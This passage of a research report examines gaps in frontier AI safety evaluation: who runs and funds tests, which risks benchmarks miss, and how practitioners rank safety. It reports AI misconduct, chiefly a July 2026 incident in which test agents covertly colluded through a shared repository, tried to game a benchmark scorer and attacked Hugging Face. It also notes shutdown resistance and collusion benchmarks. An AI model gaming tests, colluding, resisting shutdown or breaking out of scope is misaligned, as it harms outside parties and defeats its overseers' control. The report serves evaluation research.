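The study has no scores for capability reporting, so it cannot show how much less developers report on safety. Reuel and colleagues also left out joint safety evaluations with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, because these dealt with risks like biological weapons. They graded how fully a report described an evaluation, without judging the evaluation's quality.

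### Who runs the tests, and who pays?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) maps all the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and those organisations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 with outside evaluators. The 519 include capability tests, so the 68% figure does not show whether developers keep safety testing in-house more often than other testing. The paper covers an average of only seven evaluations per card, far fewer than Astra's card contains, so it probably groups tests more coarsely or includes many much shorter cards.

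If a developer runs BBQ internally and publishes the settings, anyone can still repeat the evaluation and check the score. An outside evaluation with secret prompts may be harder to check, although the evaluator has less to gain from a flattering result.

How much less developers report on safety than on capability depends on who pays for the evaluations. The mapping found that the same few evaluators work for several developers, and that developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate their models. Most of the funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. These findings are preliminary and cover only disclosed funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic money as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers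 pay into a common fund. This would weaken the link between a particular company and its evaluator, but the industry would still be paying for its own evaluation.

METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 shows how limited an outside evaluation can be. Anthropic's announcement names METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, as one of the external evaluators. METR (2026) had access to the model through Anthropic's programming interface for 10 business days, tested its capabilities with five tasks and received no payment. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

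METR disclosed all of this, but a buyer who reads only that external evaluators tested Opus 5.5 might assume that METR checked whether the model behaves safely.

Such limits are common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that a few specialist companies, non-profits and government bodies carry out most outside assessments, that these mainly cover models' capabilities, and that the evaluators depend on developers' goodwill. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) finds that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they struggle to judge whether a company's safeguards work in practice.

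### Is the gap in testing, disclosure or comparability?

For OpenAI and Anthropic, safety reporting lags behind capability reporting mainly in comparability. Their recent system cards describe extensive safety testing and include unflattering results. But outsiders lack a common set of tests and, in most cases, the means to repeat the developers' own. A table of shared benchmarks therefore greatly understates how much safety testing both companies do.

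Disclosure is a bigger problem for some subjects than for others. Meta once published detailed evaluations of bias, so it can evidently produce them. Developers are the only possible source of most of the missing information about energy use and working conditions. On privacy, developers may have less to report because reliable testing methods are scarce, as Reuel and colleagues found.

When a company publishes little, outsiders can't tell how much safety testing it did. Grok 4.1's empty columns could mean that its developer tested it carefully in private or didn't test it at all. OpenAI and Anthropic write unusually long system cards, so their example doesn't show that every developer with an empty row has done similar work.

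Outsiders can do more to close the gap in comparability than the other parts of the gap, because they can choose a set of tests and run it on every model themselves, as HELM Safety did.

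## Which risks do existing safety tests leave out?

A shared set of safety tests can only cover risks that somebody has written a test for. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations to find the risks that had no test. Few evaluations dealt with anything other than text, several ethical and social risks had no evaluation, and most evaluators tested the model on its own, without considering the setting in which people would use it.

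Evaluators, including MLCommons, have since begun to test models that accept images. But more recent reviews still find neglected risks, and most tests do not account for the setting in which a model is used.

### Known dangers and unforeseen ones

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by how much researchers already knew about the risk:

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks | Example |
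|---|---|---|
| Known risks, with preset triggers | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
| New forms of known risks | 33 | GPTFuzz, which generates new jailbreaks |
| Documented failures that safety testers neglect | 5 | CARNOVEL, which treats unfamiliar data as a safety problem |
| Unforeseen failures | 2 | LLMArena, which lets several agents interact |

A test with a fixed list of jailbreaks measures only whether a model resists those jailbreaks. Testers can't use the score to predict whether the model will resist new kinds that users invent later.

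Only two benchmarks look for unforeseen failures, which is unsurprising because a benchmark needs a scoring rule, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Once researchers have seen a group of agents copy each other into a bad decision, for example, they can write a test for it, but the failure is then no longer unforeseen. Red-teamers usually do the open-ended searching, and a count of benchmarks mostly leaves out their work.

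The five benchmarks in the third row are a better sign of neglect. Researchers have known for years that models get worse on unfamiliar data, and they know how to test for it, but few safety benchmarks include such tests.

Most of the benchmarks (143) also test only the model's response to a single message, and only 72 state which risks they cover. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and treat the counts as indicative.

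### How often, and how bad?

Pass-fail proportions are the main or only measure in 166 of the 210 benchmarks. Such a score, like AILuminate's, doesn't show how serious the failures were. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and only 14 of those justify their grades with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

A pass rate also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the frequency of unrefused requests as

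(1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries.

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the formula:

| Category | Share of real queries | Refusal rate, main table | Result as printed | Result recomputed | Refusal rate, appendix | Result with the appendix's rate |
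|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.978 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.951 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.848 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.806 | 0.0115 |

The main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, but leaves the shares of queries in the right rows. The appendix matches them all to the right categories. A later revision of the paper, with results for GPT-5.6 Sol, still contains the mistake.

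The general point still holds. All four refusal rates are between 80% and 98%, but the estimated frequencies of unrefused requests differ by a factor of about 1,000. Sexual content is the most frequent category, with about 1,150 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, compared with 120 for violence and one for self-harm. However, the paper's claim about violence is wrong. Its figures imply that unrefused requests for violent content are over 160 times as common as those for hateful content, but the correct ratio is less than 20.

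Yu and colleagues write that the calculation preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, but adding the categories together can reverse the ranking. Claude 3 Opus refuses more than the small version of Llama 3 in three of the four categories, and its average refusal rate is slightly higher (85% versus 83%). But it refuses a smaller share of requests for sexual content, which are by far the most common. By the formula, Opus would fail to refuse about 20 requests per 1,000 queries, and Llama about 14.

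These estimates assume that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. They also don't account for severity, even though one bad answer to a suicidal user may matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

Yu and colleagues included severity in a small trial benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol because ChatGPT has about 20 times as many of these conversations. The estimated harm per conversation was somewhat higher for Claude. A health ministry might start with ChatGPT, while a school choosing between the two chatbots should ignore the 14-fold difference. Both would need better data, since the estimate relies on assumed usage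 figures and on a language model's grading, which matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 sampled items.

### Do widely used benchmarks cover the EU's list?

The EU's Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that could contribute to large-scale risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many questions in six benchmarks relate to each of these 22 items.

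They began with benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had reported, and left out pure tests of coding and mathematics. Their final selection had 194,955 questions:

- MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many subjects (115,700)
- BBQ, the test of social stereotypes (58,492)
- CommonsenseQA, on everyday reasoning (10,962)
- Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (6,511)
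- Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, written by experts (2,500)
- TruthfulQA, which tries to draw out common falsehoods (790)

Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested. Three language models then labelled the same sample, and the researchers used the one that agreed best with the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label all the questions. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

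In the table, the average share is the percentage of a benchmark's questions that relate to the item, averaged over the six benchmarks. A question can relate to several items, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Item | Type | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Propensity | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 | 17.2% |
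| Using capabilities harmfully | Propensity | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Processing several media | Capability | 9,502 | 7.9% |
| Long-term planning | Capability | 851 | 3.0% |
| Manipulation and deception | Capability | 642 | 0.9% |
| Lawlessness | Propensity | 1,353 | 0.8% |
| Reasoning about itself | Capability | 11 | 0.2% |
| Misalignment with human intent | Propensity | 813 | 0.2% |
| Controlling physical systems | Capability | 277 | 0.2% |
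| Using tools | Capability | 191 | 0.1% |
| Learning new tasks | Capability | 169 | 0.1% |
| Seeking power | Propensity | 15 | 0.1% |
| Offensive hacking | Capability | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Capability | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Copying or improving itself | Capability | 0 | 0% |
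| Automating AI research | Capability | 0 | 0% |
| Colluding with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict with other AI systems | Propensity | 0 | 0% |

Some of the large numbers are misleading, as Prandi and colleagues themselves point out. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question could count as a hallucination. Many questions in the "several media" row only describe a picture in words.

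Prandi and colleagues do not question the 12.4% for using capabilities harmfully, though it is harder to believe. It comes almost entirely from HLE, because Gemini put 1,852 of that exam's 2,500 questions in this category. Expert questions with correct answers can test what a model knows, but they reveal little about how it tends to use that knowledge. The experts had labelled only 30 HLE questions, so they had little chance of catching such a mistake. Prandi and colleagues praise HLE as the only benchmark that meaningfully tests this propensity.

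The use of automatic labelling is a weaker reason to doubt the zero counts. The experts' sample was too small to show how well Gemini recognises very rare kinds of question, but the zeros are plausible even without its labels, because a multiple-choice exam cannot show whether a model would copy itself to another computer.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, which helps to explain why they found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They say they wanted to examine the benchmarks developers publicly use as evidence, and that confidential tests by outside evaluators don't provide public accountability. But their own survey of developers' reports lists SecureBio for OpenAI and Anthropic, the same two companies that reported BBQ, which they included. They also included HLE, which none of the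 five companies had reported.

Tests for at least three of the five empty categories exist elsewhere. A review of 40 agent safety benchmarks by Li and colleagues describes tests of whether agents can copy themselves (RepliBench), whether they can pursue a hidden harmful goal while being monitored (SHADE-Arena), and whether they secretly cooperate with each other (ColludeBench). Another group tested 13 models for resistance to being shut down in over 100,000 trials, and Grok 4 resisted in 97% of its trials.

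*Bench-2-CoP* shows that six well-known benchmarks contain almost nothing about several serious risks, so a developer could not meet its duties under the Code with these six alone. But the gap is in widely used benchmarks, and other researchers have already written tests for some of the missing risks.

### When models act

An agent can do direct damage that a chatbot can't, for example by deleting a file or sending money. Li and colleagues counted the benchmarks that mainly address each of ten agent risks, with some benchmarks counted under more than one risk. Nine benchmarks cover risks from several agents working together, and seven cover attacks on an agent's memory or other stored information. Loss of human control and privacy have six each, planted instructions and misuse of tools have five each, and harmful requests and misaligned goals have four each. Three cover harm to the agent's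 surroundings, and none is mainly about robustness.

These counts make the coverage look better than it is. The three benchmarks on harm to surroundings all test household robots, so they don't cover a software agent that installs a malicious tool from the internet. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and give the agents a limited set of tools. None tests how one agent's mistake spreads among agents working together in a real company.

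Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 test agents in sandboxes and only one tests them on live systems. Only six test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as resisting shutdown, and all six are from 2025 or 2026. Twenty-four measure safety without checking whether the agent is useful, so an agent that does nothing could look safe.

Li and colleagues argue that unrealistic tests make agents look safer than they are. In OpenAgentSafety, where agents use real tools inside isolated software containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of risky tasks even when the user asked for nothing harmful. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. This comparison is weak evidence because the benchmarks have different tasks and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent only, though the conclusion may well be right.

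A good result on one risk cannot make up for a missing test of another. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on several benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick was among the three best on a test of whether agents break rules to meet targets, but it followed planted instructions in 42% of InjecAgent's attacks, by far the highest rate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, known as a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the instructions clearly ruled out other methods.

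Some of the tasks were impossible by accident. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

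The agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. They had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but expected the scorer to check their methods and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an agent that submitted an improperly obtained flag would have passed, and the benchmark would have counted breaking the rules as hacking skill.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating. Of the 533 agents using the message board before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

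Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them. They also had no mandate to find out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

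Most elements of the Hugging Face attack were familiar. Researchers already had tests for collusion and for agents that break rules to reach a goal, and OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Even so, one investigator titled a personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. In Yu and colleagues' scheme, the attack fits best as a new form of known risks, a category that 33 of their 210 benchmarks test for.

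### Does any public test check whether agents stay within scope?

Several existing tests at least partly measure whether agents break rules while completing tasks. The most direct is ST-WebAgentBench, which Li and colleagues describe as 375 web tasks with rules about matters such as user consent and staying within set boundaries. Its main score combines task completion with compliance. On average, agents' scores under the rules were less than two-thirds of their ordinary completion rates, so an agent that finishes 60% of its tasks might finish fewer than 40% without breaking a rule.

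ODCV-Bench comes closer to the motive in the Hugging Face attack by placing agents in 40 workplace scenarios where breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule would help them meet a performance target. Li and colleagues compared 12 models and found serious violations in 12% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest share, and 67% for Grok 4.20, the highest. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, also reports that models rated their own actions unethical when asked about them separately. The agents at OpenAI also recognized that their actions were wrong.

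Other tests cover smaller parts of the problem:

- The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave agents 12 realistic tasks with no attacker involved, to see whether they would leak sensitive data. One of the five risks they examined was whether an agent understands the limits of its access.
- Researchers at the software company Intuit built ASTRA, which is unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways*, it has ten simulated scenarios in which users try to push agents past their guardrails.
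- The office-automation test in the Artificial Analysis index includes guardrails, but the index doesn't show violations separately.

If a test's instructions include what is off limits, the test measures whether agents obey those limits but not whether they can work them out themselves. That would not have been a problem here, because OpenAI's instructions were explicit.

None of these tests combines the conditions of the July incident: hundreds of agents working for days, a way to communicate that their developer had not intended, impossible tasks, and access to outside systems. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes OpenAI's modified version of ExploitGym, which combines a very hard task with a forbidden shortcut, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

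A better public test might not have prevented the attack either. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Maintainers of public leaderboards can't test models they can't access, so only OpenAI or an evaluator it had invited could have run the test.

Incident records can reveal failures that tests miss. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and scores each one for how far the agent overstepped its role and how much it hid. In 25 cases, the agent did both. But nobody knows how many agent runs went without incident, so we can't use the list to calculate a failure rate or determine which model is safest.

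Realistic tests are also risky. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents using models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its safety evaluations (Scientific American, *AI agents went rogue again*). To test whether agents will attack outside systems, an evaluator can simulate those systems, which protects other people but makes the test less realistic, or connect the agents to the internet and risk another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

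## How low do practitioners rank safety evaluation?

A limited search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 in which practitioners rated how well general-purpose suites cover safety or robustness, so the evidence about their priorities is indirect.

*The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use model leaderboards, comes closest to answering this question. Its interview guide includes a question about which dimensions, such as cost, fairness or reliability, interviewees wish leaderboards represented. But the interviewees are researchers choosing models for their own studies, and safety isn't among the examples. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. They found a disconnect between how useful the benchmarks are meant to be and how useful they are for evaluating deployed systems. This finding reflects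 the views of benchmark developers rather than potential users.

Four surveys asked larger groups about related subjects. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026) studied people who build AI agents for real users. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin et al., 2025) studied developers who build software on models that others trained. Scale AI's *AI Readiness Report 2024* is older and comes from a company that sells data and evaluation services. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked specialists which research would do most to prevent severe harm from AI.

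| Survey | Who answered | What they had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 29 people with agents in production or a pilot | Sort five categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment" | 38% put core technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, 3% transparency and governance |
| Scale AI | Respondents to a company's survey | Choose the criteria on which they evaluate models, with several answers allowed | Reliability 68%, performance 67%, security 62%, safety 54% |
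| Gao and colleagues | 86 developers | Rate the importance of eight safety concerns from 1 to 5 | Averages from 4.21 to 4.56 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 experts, with 3 to 16 ratings for each ranked area | Rate research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and for likely progress | Tests of dangerous capabilities near the top, defence against jailbreaks 51st of 76 |

Safety scored lowest when respondents had to weigh it against performance, and very high when they rated it on its own. This is probably due more to differences between the questions than to differences between the respondents.

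### Eleven people out of 29

Pan and colleagues collected 306 valid survey responses and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. For their main analysis, they kept only the 86 responses about systems in production or a pilot. The ranking question was in an optional second part of the questionnaire, and only 29 of those 86 people answered it. Of these, 11 people put core technical performance first (38%), five put compliance first (17%), and one put governance first (3%).

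The 29 respondents were not a random sample. Pan and colleagues found them through a Berkeley conference, an online course, an industry meetup and their professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval for that 38% would run from about 23% to 56%, and the one for compliance from about 8% to 35%. Compliance came fourth of the five categories, but it was at most two first-place votes behind second place, because the two categories directly above it received 12 between them.

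None of the five categories is called safety. They divide up the subject like this:

- **Core technical performance** covers robustness and reliability, but also growth in users, response times and limits on computing power.
- **Data and model integrity** covers the quality of data, changes in data over time, and record-keeping.
- **System integration and validation** covers older software, testing before deployment, and resistance to attack.
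- **Transparency and governance** covers explanations, bias and fairness, and who is liable for an agent's decisions.
- **Compliance and user trust** covers privacy, regulation, and whether people are willing to use the system.

The survey had no obvious category for people whose main worry was safety evaluation. Jailbreak tests belong in the third category and bias tests in the fourth, while tests of whether an agent behaves consistently belong in the first, which ranked highest at 38%. That 38% may include people who care a great deal about robustness as well as people who mainly want faster answers. Elsewhere in the survey, about 15% of respondents called delays a serious obstacle to deployment. The result therefore should not be read as 38% for performance and 3% for safety.

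Another problem is that practitioners were asked about importance, but Pan and colleagues report the answers as a ranking of challenges, from most to least challenging. A hospital might consider privacy most important but not find it challenging, because a contract with the model's developer already resolved it. That hospital should rank privacy first if asked about importance, but near the bottom if asked what is challenging.

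The interviews are better evidence that practitioners put reliability first. Seven of the 20 teams reported incomplete evaluation coverage and relied on expert review while they built their own test sets. Interviewees also said they currently put quality and correctness before security. But many had addressed security in their system design. Six teams restricted their agents to reading data, and three ran agents in isolated environments. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against reading security's low rank as a dismissal of it, since many of the agents serve a company's own employees and work under human supervision.

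The sample also excludes abandoned agents. If a bank dropped an agent because it leaked customers' data, that agent would not be among the 86 deployed systems, although the bank's managers might rank security first.

### Few teams use benchmarks of any kind

Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 (75%) evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, using user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product in use. The other five built their own benchmarks, mostly from existing material such as support tickets and logs. By this account, none of the 20 relied on a public suite, with or without safety tests, to evaluate its agent. Teams chose a model by trying out the most powerful ones available to them in their own work.

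The survey results were similar. Of 31 respondents with deployed agents, 74% had people check the outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge. Some of this checking may have been safety testing, because the questionnaire listed red-teaming among the human methods, along with expert review and citation checking. The published 74% therefore doesn't show how many teams had someone attack their agent.

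*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, whose evaluation practices ranged from informal "vibe checks" to organised evaluation. It also summarises a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms.

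Neither of these studies compares practitioners' use of safety benchmarks with their use of capability benchmarks. A team that has never run HarmBench has quite possibly never run MMLU either, so showing that practitioners neglect safety benchmarks in particular would require evidence that the same people use capability benchmarks more.

### Fourth place with a majority

In 2024 Scale AI wrote that safety was a lower priority than performance, reliability and security. Safety did come last of the four in its survey, but 54% of respondents said they evaluated models for it, 14 percentage points fewer than for reliability. The four shares add up to 251%, so the average respondent chose about two and a half criteria.

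A forced ranking of the same opinions could have made safety look far less important. Suppose 100 deployers all rate reliability 10 out of 10 and safety 9. If they can tick every criterion they use, both get 100%. If they can pick only the most important one, reliability gets 100% and safety gets 0%. A reader who saw only the second result would wrongly conclude that deployers don't care about safety.

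Forced ranking shows what a team would do first if it couldn't do everything, such as when it has one free week before a launch. It doesn't show how far apart the items are, or whether the team would ever get to the second one. Tick-boxes can show that a company tests for safety, but not how thoroughly. A company that ran five obvious prompts through a chatbot can truthfully tick "safety", and so can one that hired professional attackers.

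The surveys also differ on whether reliability is part of safety. Scale AI listed the two as separate answers, and Pan and colleagues put reliability under technical performance, but Gao and colleagues include "reliability and robustness of the model" among their eight safety concerns. Under that definition, safety would have ranked first in Scale AI's survey, with at least 68%.

Safety therefore probably appears to rank low partly because practitioners give high priority to preventing some of the same failures, such as a medical chatbot inventing a dose, under another name. Relabelling can't explain all of the low ranking, because a developer can want consistent answers about doses without caring whether the chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent.

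Scale AI's figures are two years old and predate most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' study. The company also had a commercial interest in the subject, and the same passage of its report recommends private test suites and third-party benchmarks.

### How far is concern from practice?

Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed 86 developers (a different group from Pan and colleagues' 86) and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. An incident could belong to more than one category.

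| Safety concern | Average importance (1–5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content in data used for fine-tuning | 4.56 | 66 |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 18 |
| Unsafe content in the model's original training data | 4.52 | 4 |
| Unsafe storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 27 |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 242 |
| Reliability and robustness | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 283 |
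| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 270 |

Between 78% and 97% of the developers rated each concern as very or extremely important. Nothing in these answers suggests that developers think safety is unimportant. But they could rate every concern highly because they didn't have to weigh safety against speed, cost or accuracy. They came closest to doing so when they were asked separately whether trade-offs between performance and safety were a challenge. Most (64%) agreed, but this was the lowest share for any of the 11 challenges listed.

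The developers rated their own practices on a scale from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task"). Testing the model's safety averaged 3.07, building a dataset for such tests 3.01, and collecting users' feedback about safety 2.86, the lowest of the eight practices surveyed. These ratings can't be compared directly with the importance ratings because the two scales have different lengths and labels. A rating of 3 is also weak evidence of how good the testing was, since teams could fairly say that they tested for safety whether they did a little or a lot. One interviewee's team picked some questions at random to see whether the model gave safe answers, while another team combined automated scores with human review.

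Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are well aware of safety but often do too little about it early on, when they prepare a project and choose a model. This stage is the most relevant to this report because it is when a developer would look at a benchmark suite, but it is also where the evidence is thinnest. Only five of the 18 interviewees mentioned studying information about a model, such as papers or benchmark results, and only three mentioned examining the data behind it. The survey left these practices out because it covered only those that at least half of the interviewees had brought up. The conclusion therefore depends on most of the 18 interviewees not mentioning these practices. That is some evidence, since the interviewers asked about safety in model selection, but a survey question would have provided stronger evidence.

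The comparison with incidents is suggestive at most. Irresponsible use received the lowest importance rating but was the third most common kind of incident. However, the highest and lowest ratings differ by only 0.35 points, and the database includes incidents that few of these developers could have prevented, such as self-driving cars running red lights. Only four incidents involved original training data, but that doesn't show that developers worry about it too much, because outsiders rarely find out when a training set contains private photographs.

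Gao and colleagues did ask about gaps in testing, and 85% of the developers agreed that a lack of metrics and benchmarks for safety was a challenge. One interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." This is the best evidence in any of the four surveys that practitioners consider safety poorly covered rather than unimportant, but it is weak. The developers agreed with nearly all of the 11 challenges listed, and this one came seventh, with an average of 4.09 out of 5. The question was also about safety tests in general, not those in general-purpose suites.

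People who agree to talk about safety may care about it more than their colleagues do. Gao and colleagues wrote to 667 Hugging Face users, of whom 13 gave interviews, and recruited the other five interviewees from their own contacts. The survey respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and nearly half had only one or two years' experience with deep learning.

### Do experts rank safety higher?

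O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

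Of the 76 areas, the experts ranked tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers second, tests for deception and related behaviour third, and tests of hacking ability fifth. They ranked defence against jailbreaks and planted instructions 51st, and robustness to adversarial changes in the input 65th. They favoured tests of what a model could do in the worst case, and were less enthusiastic about much of what HELM Safety and AILuminate cover. Comparing these rankings with the 3% for governance therefore doesn't show that experts care about safety and practitioners don't.

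Bias and harmful output, which published safety benchmarks commonly test, don't appear in the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, because two or fewer people had rated them. "Mitigating harmful outputs" was one of the 29. Its absence reflects who answered the survey, so we can't infer from it what experts in general think of that area.

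Small changes in the ratings could alter the exact ranks even of the areas that stayed in. Three people rated the tests for chemical, biological and similar dangers, with averages of 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for progress, for a score of 20.22. If one of them had given one point less for importance, the score would have been 4.33 × 4.33 ≈ 18.78, and the area would have dropped from second to fifth. Respondents also rated only fields they had some expertise in, so different people scored different areas, and some may have been scoring their own. The result for "evaluation methodology and metrics", which came 14th, is more reliable because it had 14 or 15 ratings on each question and the experts agreed unusually closely.

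Even with perfect samples, researchers and deployers would have good reasons to answer differently. Almost nothing that could go wrong at an airline's refund desk would meet the threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion. A wrong refund costs the airline money immediately, whereas the harm from a biological attack would fall on everyone, and the airline could do little to prevent one by choosing a different chatbot. A deployer can also stop an agent from issuing refunds without approval, while a researcher who studies a general-purpose model has to consider users who will impose no such limits.

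The two groups were also considering different decisions. The experts were in effect advising on how to spend research money, and an area can deserve more of it because no good test exists yet. The practitioners were thinking about a product that had to work. The same person could consistently tell O'Brien and colleagues that tests for deception deserve $10 million and tell Pan and colleagues that her own agent's main problem is getting the invoices right.

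## Why do practitioners give safety benchmarks low priority?

Practitioners may give safety benchmarks low priority for five reasons. The scores may not apply to the product a team is deploying. People may disagree about which replies are harmful. Teams may rely on other safeguards, such as limiting what an agent can do, having staff check its work and trusting the model's developer. They may also lack the knowledge or budget to run the tests. Companies may gain little by publishing results.

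Of the five explanations, poor fit has the most direct support, but none of the studies below had practitioners choose among them. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, which are good at revealing people's reasons but don't reliably show how common those reasons are.

### Scores that don't fit the deployment

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight did research, eight worked on products and three worked on policy. The product group included a nurse, a chief technology officer, several engineers and a venture capitalist. The researchers found the interviewees through professional contacts, recommendations and social media in September 2024. Few had rejected benchmarks, so the sample probably leans towards people who find them useful.

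All 19 used benchmarks to compare models. A product team, for example, might check whether a new version of its model did worse than the last one. One research scientist described colleagues working late to fix a model before release because its scores had dropped.

A better score was usually enough for the researchers, since it showed that a new method had improved on the old one. Product and policy staff also needed to know whether a model was good enough to use, and they couldn't learn that from a ranking. An AI engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm can't tell from these scores whether to use the models now or wait until they reach 95%. If human lawyers score 60%, the models are already doing very well.

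The gap between what benchmarks measured and what practitioners needed to know was wider for safety. One research scientist's company defined safety by its own policy, so no public test could measure it. A policy researcher said that comparing models' risks was feasible, but that estimating the absolute risk of one model was much harder because people use models differently from how benchmarks test them. A doctoral student who worked on medical AI found that scores on multiple-choice questions didn't reflect how models performed in a clinic.

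Hardy and colleagues interpret these answers with a theory that people adopt new technology only if they expect it to help them, find it easy to use, believe that others want them to use it, and have the necessary support. Benchmarks generally met the last three conditions, but product and policy staff doubted that the scores would help them.

However, most of these complaints were about benchmarks in general. For example, a software developer called the questions in MMLU, a capability benchmark, "awful". Poor fit can therefore explain why a product team gives all public benchmarks low priority, but not why it would rank safety tests below capability tests.

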